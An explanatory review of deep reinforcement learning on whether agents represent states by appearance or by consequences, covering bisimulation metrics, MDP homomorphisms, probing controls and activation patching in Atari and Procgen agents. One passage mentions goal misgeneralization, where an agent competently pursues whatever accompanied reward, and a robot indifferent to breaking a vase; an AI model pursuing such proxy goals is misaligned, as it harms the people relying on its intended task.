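# Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Represent States by Their Consequences or by Their Appearance?

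## What would it mean to represent a state by its consequences?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. An agent that plays a video game receives the picture on the screen, presses a button, and receives the next picture and perhaps some points. Over millions of these steps, it learns to press the buttons that earn more points. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which training adjusts to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

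The network computes a series of intermediate results between receiving the picture and choosing a button. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) describe a common arrangement in which an encoder turns the observation into a list of numbers, called the representation, and another part of the network uses only those numbers to compute an action or an estimate of future reward. They give the example of a self-driving car in a city. Its sensors detect traffic lights, pedestrians and the speed of other cars, but also the colour of the buildings and the kind of trees along the road, which don't matter for driving. A good encoder would keep information about the lights and pedestrians and discard information about the trees.

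The later layers receive only the representation, so they usually respond in nearly the same way to observations with nearly the same representation. It therefore matters a good deal which observations the agent represents similarly. One might hope that a trained agent gives similar representations to states with the same consequences, even if they look different. "Consequences" could mean the action a state calls for, how much reward is available from it, or everything that might follow. Even in tiny tasks, two states can match in one of these senses and differ in another. Defining these differences exactly requires some notation.

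### Decision processes, policies and values

The standard formal model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s, a) that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Real agents often observe less than the full state. A single frame of a video game doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the network is commonly given the last few frames together. The definitions of similarity below assume that the observation is enough to identify the state.

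A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns each state either one action or a set of probabilities over actions. Following a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the return is their discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case.

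The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the average return if the agent first takes action a and only then follows π. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state at once, and V* and Q* stand for the values it achieves. They obey the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · (average of V* over the next states, weighted by P(s, a)) ]

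The equation defines a state's value in terms of the values of the states that follow it. The definitions of similarity below that extend furthest into the future are recursive in the same way.

### Five rooms

A small invented task can distinguish the candidate meanings. An agent starts in one of five rooms, chooses Left or Right, and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Four of the rooms are red and look identical except for a small number on the wall. The fifth is blue.

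| Room | Colour | Reward for Left | Reward for Right | Best action | Value V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | red | 1 | 0 | Left | 1 |
| s2 | blue | 1 | 0 | Left | 1 |
| s3 | red | 0 | 1 | Right | 1 |
| s4 | red | 0.5 | 0 | Left | 0.5 |
| s5 | red | 1 | 1 | either | 1 |

Appearance similarity is how close two observations are, measured for example by the average pixel-by-pixel difference between two pictures. It does not depend on rewards or transitions. By this measure, s1 is very close to s3, s4 and s5, and the blue room s2 is far from all of them, although s2 is the only room that works exactly as s1 does.

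Two states have action similarity when the same action is right in both. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, distinguish two versions, depending on whether the optimal policy or a particular trained agent picks the same action in both states. In the example, s1, s2 and s4 have action similarity because Left is best in each, and s5 has it with them if the agent breaks the tie in favour of Left.

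Knowing only the best action in each state may be enough for an agent that has finished learning, but it can be too little for one that is still learning. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise earlier proofs about what happens when an agent treats a group of states as a single state. If the grouping preserves the optimal Q-values, both planning and Q-learning (estimating Q-values from experience) still arrive at a policy that is optimal in the original task. If it preserves only the optimal action, either method can settle on a worse policy. For example, if a junction in front of the rooms had one door to s1 and another to s4, an agent that had merged the two rooms because Left is best in each would give both the same blended value, and would have no reason to prefer the door that leads to twice the reward. In a small grid world that Walsh and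 colleagues built, grouping by optimal action discarded everything except the agent's horizontal position, and standard planning using only that position gave a suboptimal policy.

Two states are value-similar when their expected future rewards are close. This groups s1, s2, s3 and s5 together and leaves s4 out. But Left is the correct action in s1 and the wrong one in s3, so an agent whose representation kept only the value could predict reward but could not choose an action. Keeping the Q-value of every action, instead of only the value of the best one, fixes this. In the five rooms, the episode ends after one choice, so states have equal Q-values when each action earns the same reward in both, and only s1 and s2 match.

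### Bisimulation

Bisimulation is a stricter relation that comes from outside machine learning. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari et al., 2023) traces it to the computer scientists Robin Milner and David Park, who introduced it around 1980 to decide when two computing processes behave identically. Others extended it to probabilistic processes, and in 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig added rewards so that it applied to MDPs.

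The definition starts from an equivalence relation, a sorting of all states into classes that do not overlap. Such a sorting is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy two conditions for every action a:

- the rewards are equal, R(s, a) = R(t, a);
- for every class C, the probability of landing in C after action a is the same from s as from t.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. Their next states must fall into the same classes with the same probabilities, but they need not be the same states. Two bisimilar states may therefore lead to futures that have no images in common, provided those futures are also equivalent.

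The definition refers to the classes it defines, but repeated splitting finds them without circularity. Suppose the example also has two corridors, c1 and c4, which give no reward. Whatever action the agent takes, c1 leads to s1 and c4 leads to s4. The procedure starts with every state in one class. Splitting by reward separates s3, s4 and s5 from each other and from the pair s1 and s2. The corridors stay in one class with the state in which episodes end, because none of the three gives any reward. The next split is by the class each state leads to. It separates all three, because c1 leads to the class of s1, c4 leads to the class of s4, and the end state leads only to itself. A further round changes nothing, so the only bisimilar pair is s1 and s2, the red room and its blue twin.

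Exact bisimulation is brittle, though. A room that paid 0.999 for Left would count as no more like s1 than a room that paid nothing. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, point out that the probabilities in practical models are mostly estimates from data, so that a tiny error can separate states which are really equivalent. Their answer is a graded version, the bisimulation metric, which gives any two states a distance d(s, t). With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is the solution of

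d(s, t) = max over a of [ (1 − γ)·|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ·W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

For each action, the first term in the equation is the difference in immediate reward between the two states, and the second is the difference between where the action might lead from each. The distance between the states is the largest weighted sum of these terms across all actions. It is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

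W is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are by the least work needed to turn one into the other. If the probabilities are piles of earth sitting on states, moving earth from state x to state y takes work equal to the amount moved times d(x, y), and W is the total work under the best plan. The equation is recursive because d appears both on its left side and inside W.

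The choice of W matters because a simpler measure, such as total variation, adds up the differences in probability state by state, and so treats a corridor to s1 and a corridor to s2 as leading to completely different places. Under W, moving probability from s1 to s2 adds nothing to the distance, so the two corridors are identical.

For the five rooms the second term vanishes, since every choice leads to the same end state, and what remains is one tenth of the largest difference in reward:

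- d(s1, s2) = 0
- d(s1, s3) = 0.1
- d(s1, s4) = 0.05
- d(s1, s5) = 0.1

The corridors have equal rewards, so only the second term contributes to their distance, which depends on where they lead: d(c1, c4) = 0.9 × d(s1, s4) = 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Two corridors that look identical and give the same reward can therefore still be apart if they lead to different rooms. A third corridor, which led to s1 with probability 0.8 and to s4 with probability 0.2, would be much closer to c1. One fifth of the probability has to move a distance of 0.05, so W is 0.01 and d is 0.009. Differences between rooms thus carry back to the states that precede them, shrinking by a factor of γ at each step.

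What makes the metric attractive is a guarantee that Ferns and colleagues proved:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)/(1 − γ)

The bound follows from the Bellman equation, because two states can differ in value only if their immediate rewards or the values of their next states differ. Suppose that differences in value among the next states, scaled by 1 − γ, never exceed the distances between them. Then the average values under two distributions over next states, scaled the same way, differ by at most the transport distance between the distributions, and the bound carries over to the states one step earlier. Starting with all values and distances at zero and repeating this step proves the bound in general. The bound is tight for s1 and s4, whose values differ by 0.5, which equals 0.05/0.1. It is also tight for the corridors, whose values are 0.9 and 0.45. For s1 and s3, it permits a difference of 1,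 but the true difference is 0. A small distance therefore guarantees similar values, but states that are far apart can also have the same value.

Some papers leave out the factor 1 − γ in front of the reward term. This makes distances ten times larger when γ is 0.9, and the bound no longer has a denominator.

One can compute the metric by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly. After n rounds the error is at most γⁿ, so with γ = 0.9 about 44 rounds bring it below 0.01. Each round is slow because it requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. The total work grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. This rules out exact computation for any task with camera images, so later methods use substitutes. For example, Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, trained networks to predict rewards and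 their own next representations.

### When the actions change names

Bisimulation compares actions by name, Left with Left and Right with Right. It therefore places s1 and s3 as far apart as two of these rooms can be, even though they are mirror images, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives none.

Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, dealt with such cases by means of the MDP homomorphism. This is a mapping from a task to a simpler task. It has a function f that sends each state s to an abstract state f(s), and for each state s a separate function g_s that sends the actions available there to abstract actions. Every abstract action must have at least one real action behind it in each of the states concerned. The mapping must also preserve two things:

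- the reward, so that R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a), where R′ is the reward function of the simpler task;
- the dynamics, so that the probability of moving to an abstract state in the simpler task equals the total probability of moving to any of the real states behind it.

The function g_s may differ from state to state, and Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, call this state-dependent recoding of actions a key innovation of the definition. In the five rooms, f can send s1, s2 and s3 to one abstract room with two actions, "rewarded" and "unrewarded". The function g_s then maps Left to "rewarded" in s1 and s2, and Right to "rewarded" in s3. Room s5 cannot join them because both of its actions give a reward of 1, so neither can map to "unrewarded". Room s4 is also excluded because no action there gives a reward of 1.

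Ravindran and Barto's example is a square grid with the goal in one corner. Two cells that mirror each other across the diagonal are equivalent if "east" in one cell corresponds to "north" in the other. Without this relabelling, the grid cannot be reduced to a smaller task. They proved that corresponding state-action pairs have equal optimal Q-values, and that an optimal policy for the smaller task translates back into an optimal policy for the larger one.

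*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) describes a more physical example, walking. "Advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is planted, and the left leg when the right one is planted. The action's label changes, but its function stays the same. The lax bisimulation metric is a graded counterpart of homomorphism that compares each action with its best match in the other state, rather than with the action of the same name. On the scale used above, it puts s1 and s3 at distance 0 and leaves s1 and s5 at 0.1. If every action keeps its name, homomorphism reduces to ordinary bisimulation.

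### Counting only what the agent does

Rooms s1 and s5 differ only in what happens after Right, and a competent agent in s1 never goes right. The metric still puts them 0.1 apart because it takes the maximum over all actions, including those no sensible agent would choose. Castro (2019) calls this pessimism in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, and gives an example in which two states have equal optimal values but the bisimulation distance between them can be arbitrarily large. This is partly the labelling problem again, since the best action has a different name in each state. But allowing actions to change names does not remove the pessimism, as s1 and s5 show.

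Castro therefore defined a version of bisimulation relative to a policy. First average the rewards and the transitions over the actions that π would take in each state, which gives R^π(s) and P^π(s). Then drop the maximum:

d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ·W(P^π(s), P^π(t))

Action labels no longer matter, because no action appears in the equation. Actions that π never takes don't matter either. The corresponding guarantee is |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t). Castro's equation omits the factor 1 − γ. With that factor restored for comparison, the distances from s1 under the optimal policy are 0 to s2, s3 and s5, and 0.05 to s4.

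In these rooms, policy-dependent bisimulation groups states the same way as value similarity, but only because the episodes end immediately. The two measures differ for a sixth room that gives a reward of 0.9 for Left and nothing for Right, and corridor c1, which gives no reward but leads to a room with a value of 1. Under the optimal policy, both states have a value of 0.9, but their policy-dependent distance is 0.18 because the reward comes immediately in the room and a step later from the corridor. Policy-dependent bisimulation therefore still compares states by the sequence of events that follows, but only the sequence this particular agent would bring about.

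One drawback is that the distances change throughout training, because the policy does. For an agent that chooses at random, the average reward is 0.5 in s1 and 1 in s5, so the two rooms are 0.05 apart. They merge only as the agent learns to avoid Right in s1. Another drawback is that an agent that has merged the rooms is poorly prepared if the left door jams, because the rooms differ only in the result of an action it has stopped taking.

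| Compared with s1 | Appearance | Best action | Value | Bisimulation distance | Homomorphic | Distance under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | far | same | same | 0 | yes | 0 |
| s3 | near | different | same | 0.1 | yes | 0 |
| s4 | near | same | different | 0.05 | no | 0.05 |
| s5 | near | same, if ties go Left | same | 0.1 | no | 0 |

The relations also differ in larger tasks. Halvagal and colleagues compared pairs of positions in a simulated maze modelled on one that neuroscientists use with mice, and found that about 30% of all pairs shared a best action but 2.4% were equivalent under an MDP homomorphism. Most of the homomorphic pairs (62%) also shared a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were homomorphic. So if a network groups states with the same best action together, that is very weak evidence that it also tracks where those states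 lead.

### Why it matters which relation a network follows

The choice of relation may not affect how an agent behaves in the situations it trained on, because networks organised in quite different ways can all produce the right actions there. The difference appears in new situations.

Suppose an agent has trained only in s1 and then meets the other rooms. If closeness in its representation follows bisimulation, the blue room s2 has the same representation as s1, and the agent correctly goes left the first time it sees blue. If closeness follows appearance, s2 is far from anything familiar, and the agent's behaviour there is unpredictable. Room s3 is then close to s1, so the agent goes left there too and earns nothing. Echchahed and Castro state more generally that states close together in a good representation should have similar values, even when their observations are far apart, because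 an estimate learned for one state then carries over to its unseen neighbours.

Consequence-based similarity is limited by its definitions, which make all of these consequences relative to a reward function. In a four-state example from Ferns and colleagues, all the states are bisimilar when none gives a reward, but adding a small reward to one state splits them into different classes. If a household robot's training reward never depended on whether it knocked over a vase, and the vase never got in its way, then the state with the vase whole and the state with it broken are bisimilar, at distance zero. An encoder that followed bisimulation perfectly would not encode the difference. The formalism also doesn't distinguish what the designers wanted from whatever happened to accompany reward during training. An agent can learn to pursue the latter and do so competently in new surroundings, a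 failure called goal misgeneralization.

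## How can one tell what a network treats as similar?

Researchers can record every activation in an agent's network, but the numbers come without labels. To find out whether two states have similar activations because they lead to the same rewards, or only because both are red, one has to relate the activations to known facts about the states. To say that a network "represents" some piece of information can then mean three different things:

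- The information is decodable: a simple function can recover it from the activations.
- It organises the representation: states that agree on it lie close together, and states that differ on it lie further apart.
- The network uses it: the agent would act differently if that part of its activations changed.

The five rooms show how the first two can disagree. Suppose an encoder turns each room into two numbers. The first is 0 for red and 10 for blue, and the second is +1 if Left gives reward and −1 if Right does. Then s1 becomes (0, 1), its blue twin s2 becomes (10, 1), and the red room s3, where only Right gives reward, becomes (0, −1). The rewarded side can be decoded perfectly from the second number. But colour dominates the distances, so s1 lies 2 away from s3 and 10 away from s2, with which it is bisimilar.

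Whether the agent uses the rewarded side depends on the next layer. Suppose this layer computes a × colour + b × side, and the agent goes left when the result is positive. With a = 0 and b = 1, it acts correctly in all three rooms, however far apart they are in the representation. But if the agent trained only in red rooms, nothing in training would push a towards 0. The colour number was always 0 there, so a never affected the result and would stay near its starting value. If that value were −0.2, the result in the blue room would be −2 + 1 = −1, and the agent would go right. It would fail because of how the representation was organised, even though the information about the rewarded side was present and in use.

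### Reading information out with a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on thousands of states, record one layer's activations, and label each state with the quantity's value. They train the probe on some of these states, leaving the network unchanged, and test the probe on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear one is usually a small neural network. For a quantity such as a ball's position, the usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

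A high score means little without controls. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied three controls to two networks that predict future frames of Atari games, including Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks.

One control trains the same probe on raw pixels. It recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), so an equally good score from the networks is no evidence that they learned anything about the paddle. For the ball's horizontal position, raw pixels scored −1.31 and the two networks scored 0.85 and 0.81, so the networks made that position much easier to recover. Another control uses an untrained network with random weights to show how much the architecture contributes by itself, and it scored −1.21 for the ball. The last control shuffles the labels to show how well the probe can score without a real link between states and labels,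 and it scored −0.51.

Many researchers prefer linear probes because a later layer could perform the same weighted sum. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls this a decent heuristic but notes that some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear maps too permissive, and that there is evidence that a network trained on the game Othello encodes the board nonlinearly. A linear probe can also miss information that a nonlinear probe finds. In a late layer of one of Zhang's networks, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball and the nonlinear probe scored 0.91.

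Another worry is that a more powerful probe may work out the answer itself. The pictures of s1 and s3 differ in the small number on the wall, so a large enough probe could learn the paying side straight from the pixels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem in a language network. They gave every word a random tag, the same one each time the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

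Selectivity is still in regular use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a standard baseline. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a representation can still carry information about random tags, because activations that identify a word also contain what is needed to find its tag. A more careful control breaks only the link being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because a probe could otherwise score well by recognising the position. For a game, one could shuffle labels among frames from the same stage of play.

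Even a probe that passes its controls may be detecting something that only correlates with what it is meant to measure. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed a robot-control network for the fraction of a task still to be done. The probe reached an R² of 0.95, and probes trained on shuffled labels did far worse. They then kept the images of the original task but changed the instruction, for instance from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple there. The probe's output hardly changed, although the robot had made no progress on the new task, so the probe had probably relied on vision alone. Retraining on such mismatched cases made the probe respond to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary cases fell to 0.33. The equivalent test for whether a network represents consequences is to include states that look alike but lead to different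 futures.

### Labels from a game's memory

Probes need correct labels, which are hard to get for camera images but easier to get for old video games. The Atari 2600 console keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used commented versions of the games' code to find which byte holds which variable. They identified 308 variables in 22 games, including the positions of the player and enemies, the score, and which bricks remain.

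They used these labels to compare encoders, most of which had trained without rewards or labels. For each variable, a linear probe had to predict which of a byte's 256 possible values was correct. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false answers.

| Encoder | Mean F1, all games | Small objects only |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guesses the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
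| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Trained to compress and redraw the frame | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Trained to predict the next frame's pixels | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Anand and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Trained on the labels themselves | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The untrained network did better than the one trained to redraw the frame. Anand and colleagues suggest that training on pixels gives little incentive to capture a ball or a missile, because these objects cover so few pixels. Their own method trains the encoder to match parts of one frame with the frame that follows it. In the game Boxing, a related earlier method that also contrasts true with false continuations had an F1 of 0.79 for the on-screen clock but 0.04 for each boxer's vertical position, probably because the clock alone was enough to tell which moments belonged together.

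The benchmark measures only what Anand and colleagues call explicitness, the degree to which a linear function can recover each variable. An encoder could score perfectly and still arrange states by appearance, as the two-number code for the rooms does. The score also counts variables that have no effect on reward, which an encoder that followed bisimulation exactly would discard. A high score therefore shows that the encoder preserves the game's variables, not that it groups states by their consequences.

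Researchers still use the labels, often for new purposes. Zhang's probes relied on them. *APF+* (2025) gives an agent the memory variables in place of a learned encoder's output, to see how close the encoder comes to perfect information. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) adapts the benchmark to partly hidden screens. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) rebuilds the console as a program that lets one trace how a small change in one quantity affects later ones. Its tests compare all 128 bytes of memory with a reference emulator's on every frame, across 64 games.

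### Measuring which states lie close together

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, tests organisation directly. Halvagal and colleagues applied it to their maze agents as follows:

1. Record the activations of one layer for every state, and subtract the average so that they centre on zero.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of states. It is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
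3. Average the similarity over the pairs that some relation treats as equivalent, such as all pairs with the same best action.
4. Compare this average with the average over all pairs, and with the same figures for the network before training.

The method gives 0.84 for s1 and s3, and −0.96 for the bisimilar pair s1 and s2, when applied to the two-number code for the three states. It detects that the code is organised by colour, which a probe for the rewarded side would miss.

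The comparisons in the last step are essential because similarity in the maze rose among all pairs early in training and only later became selective. A rise among the chosen pairs is therefore not enough to show that the network groups states by the relation being tested. Most homomorphic pairs in the maze also share a best action, so a network that grouped states only by action would seem to follow homomorphism to some extent. The most informative pairs are those that match under one relation but not the other, such as s1 with s2 and s1 with s3. The method also assumes that each observation identifies one state, which is not true for agents that must remember what they can no longer see.

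A deeper objection, from Lampinen (2025) in *Representation biases*, is that networks tend to represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, even when they compute both. The experiments behind this claim, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found similar effects for features that are more common or learned earlier. So two networks can compute the same functions but have different similarity structures. In the rooms, colour might take up ten units and the rewarded side two just because colour is easier to learn. This is a good reason not to infer what a network computes from the distances between its representations. But those distances still matter for what it learns next, because the same experiments found that these biases influence which features a model uses in a later classification task.

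To show how a network organises states, papers often use a map made by t-SNE, a method that places points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. Such maps are weak evidence about distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce the same map as data with strong ones. t-SNE gives each neighbour a share of a total weight, and adding a constant to all the squared distances multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the shares stay the same. For example, if some pairs of states are 2 apart and others 10, adding 1,000 to the squared distances makes them about 31.7 and 33.2 apart without changing the map.

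Biologists have argued about this too. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) arranged cell data in the shape of an elephant and preserved distances about as well as t-SNE. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that distances are the wrong test. On the same data, a cell's neighbours belonged to its own type more than 90% of the time on the t-SNE map, compared with less than 62% on the elephant. They recommend using maps to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses on the original data. For an agent, this can be done with similarity analysis on the full activations.

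### Changing the activations

To find out what the network uses, which neither probes nor distances show, researchers change its activations and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the copied activations affect the output. In the rooms, copying the second number from s3 into s1 would turn Left into Right. Copying the colour number from s2 into s1 would not change the action if a = 0, but would also turn Left into Right if a = −0.2, exposing the network's faulty dependence on colour.

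Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, replaced activations in an image network that counts objects and compared the results with probes. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from image patches that contained objects, yet replacing those patches' activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same patches, but copying one patch's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. So a probe's accuracy on a set of activations may not show whether they affect the network's answer.

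Patching replaces many activations at once. To test one variable, researchers often shift the activations along the direction that a linear probe has found for it, or remove that direction. This can mislead, because almost any disturbance changes the output. Zhang shifted activations along the probe directions for the ball and the paddle, found that larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97, and concluded that the network uses these variables. But the measure of change, KL divergence, grows roughly with the square of a small shift in nearly any direction, and evenly spaced numbers starting from zero correlate with their squares at about 0.97. The correlation therefore cannot distinguish the ball's direction from a random one. The paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball's, which is somewhat more informative, but Zhang reports no random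 directions to compare either with.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) made that comparison in a network that learned to solve Sudokus and mazes from worked solutions. A probe could tell with 94.5% accuracy whether the network's path connected start and goal. Removing the directions found by such probes from the activations had no more effect than removing random directions. The activations as a whole did matter, since copying one of the network's two internal states from a different maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth of its 16 steps onward.

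A null result can also be ambiguous. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted their robot network's activations to indicate that the task was a fifth further along, but probes on later layers detected no change, and the robot did not act as it would at that later point. This rules out simple control along that one direction at that layer, but the network might still track progress in some other form. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that when researchers remove a component, later parts of the network can partly compensate, which hides the component's normal role. A large effect can also mislead. In their example, suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops the song because it also disrupts regions downstream, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover.

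Hu and colleagues recommend predicting in advance which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. If a network uses a direction to represent the ball's position, shifting the network's activations along that direction should move the ball in the predicted frame by the expected amount and leave the score unchanged.

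## What do ordinary agents learn without any special training signal?

In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, described the deep Q-network, or DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen. The network receives the last few frames and outputs one number per action, its estimate of that action's Q-value. After a step of experience, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

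r + γ · (the highest estimated Q-value in the next state)

The training target comes from applying the Bellman equation to a single step. A copy of the network, called the target network, estimates the value of the next state, and the algorithm updates this copy only occasionally so that the target doesn't constantly shift. Training doesn't directly constrain the hidden layers, which can represent states in any way that makes the outputs accurate.

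Mnih and colleagues made a t-SNE map of the activations in an agent's last hidden layer as it played Space Invaders. Some states that looked different but had similar expected reward lay close together. So ordinary training might be enough to group states by their consequences, at least in the narrow sense of how much reward follows.

### Reading the maps

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) built a method around such maps. They recorded the 512 activations of a DQN's last hidden layer for each of 120,000 game states, mapped them with t-SNE, coloured the points by quantities such as the ball's position, and interpreted the clusters by hand.

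In Breakout, a good player digs a tunnel through one side of the bricks so that the ball bounces above them. Three clusters held states in which the agent was digging, and it left these clusters only when the tunnel was open. Other clusters held the states that followed. One cluster came from an emulator bug that sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states values as high as those of the other tunnel states, and Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that it had learned from the game's dynamics and not only from pixels.

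Other clusters are harder to interpret. In Seaquest, a submarine game, states clustered mainly by how much oxygen remained and whether a rescued diver was on board. In Pacman, they clustered by how many bricks were left to eat. These quantities affect the future, but they are also visible on the screen, so a network that sorted pictures by appearance could produce similar clusters.

Some evidence also suggested that agents responded to differences in appearance that had no effect on play. After a player clears the first screen of Breakout, worth 448 points, the game presents a second one that differs only in the score displayed. The best agents of the time stopped at around 450 points. Zahavy and colleagues found that small changes to the score's pixels affected the network's value estimates, and suspected that this kept the agent from treating the second screen like the first. They proposed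 testing this by hiding the score during training, but did not run the test.

In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) objected that Atari scenes vary too little to show whether such clusters reflect meaning or similar pixels. They instead used Procgen, a set of games in which a program generates new levels with different layouts. They trained their agents with PPO, an algorithm that directly adjusts how an agent chooses actions, and added a module that compressed each state to two numbers and assigned it to one of eight clusters.

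The clusters corresponded to recognisable behaviour, such as walking along a ledge before jumping to a higher one. In the game Ninja, the average pixel distance between a state and its cluster's mean image was 88 for an untrained network and 142 for a trained one. The trained network's distance was also larger in FruitBot (100 versus 77) and Jumper (110 versus 105). Trained networks therefore seem to group states that look less alike. But the paper doesn't make clear whether both networks processed the same frames, and a trained agent travels further and meets more varied scenes, which could also increase the distance. Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters and mostly agreed that each showed a consistent skill, with average ratings between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5. They saw no clusters from an untrained network for comparison.

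The larger problem is that these agents were not quite ordinary, because the module's training signal also shaped their features and the module passed its cluster labels back to the part that chose actions. When Zhang and colleagues used t-SNE to map a plain PPO agent for the game CoinRun, they saw no clear clusters.

Some behavioural clusters depended on simple visual cues. In Ninja, the agent earns its reward by touching a mushroom at the far right of the level. States entered the cluster for approaching the mushroom when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode, the agent walked back and forth near the wall for a long time with no mushroom in sight. In Jumper, the researchers deleted the carrot the agent was about to touch, and the state stayed in the same cluster because the on-screen radar still pointed to the carrot's location.

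### What a value-based network has to keep apart

One can work out part of the answer from the structure of a DQN. Its last step is a weighted sum, Q(s, a) = w_a · φ(s) + b_a, where φ(s) is the last hidden layer's representation of state s, and w_a and b_a are the weights and the constant for action a. Subtracting this expression for two states gives

|Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)| ≤ ‖w_a‖ · ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If two states have different Q-values for some action, an accurate network must keep their representations at least a certain distance apart. But it doesn't have to bring states with equal Q-values together, because their representations can differ in any direction that the output weights ignore. In the five rooms, a DQN has to separate s1 from s3, where the rewarded action is different. It may or may not merge s1 with its blue twin s2.

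In *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek (2021) measured the distances between states in an agent's hidden layer during training. The agent moves on a three-by-three grid, can rotate or step forward, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. Each observation also includes an irrelevant feature with five possible values, so every real state has five bisimilar copies. The task is small enough to compute the bisimulation metric exactly. They correlated the hidden-layer distances with the bisimulation distance, the difference in immediate reward, and the difference in optimal Q-values. They considered a correlation of 1 with the bisimulation distance ideal.

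The network first separated the states that earn an immediate reward from all the others. After the target network's first update, states one step further from the reward formed their own cluster, and later updates extended this to more distant states. The match with the bisimulation metric improved during this period. Then, as the agent settled on the optimal policy, the correlation with Q-values rose to nearly 1 and the match with bisimulation, which did not reach 1 in any experiment, declined. Results were comparable in a larger grid and two other small navigation tasks.

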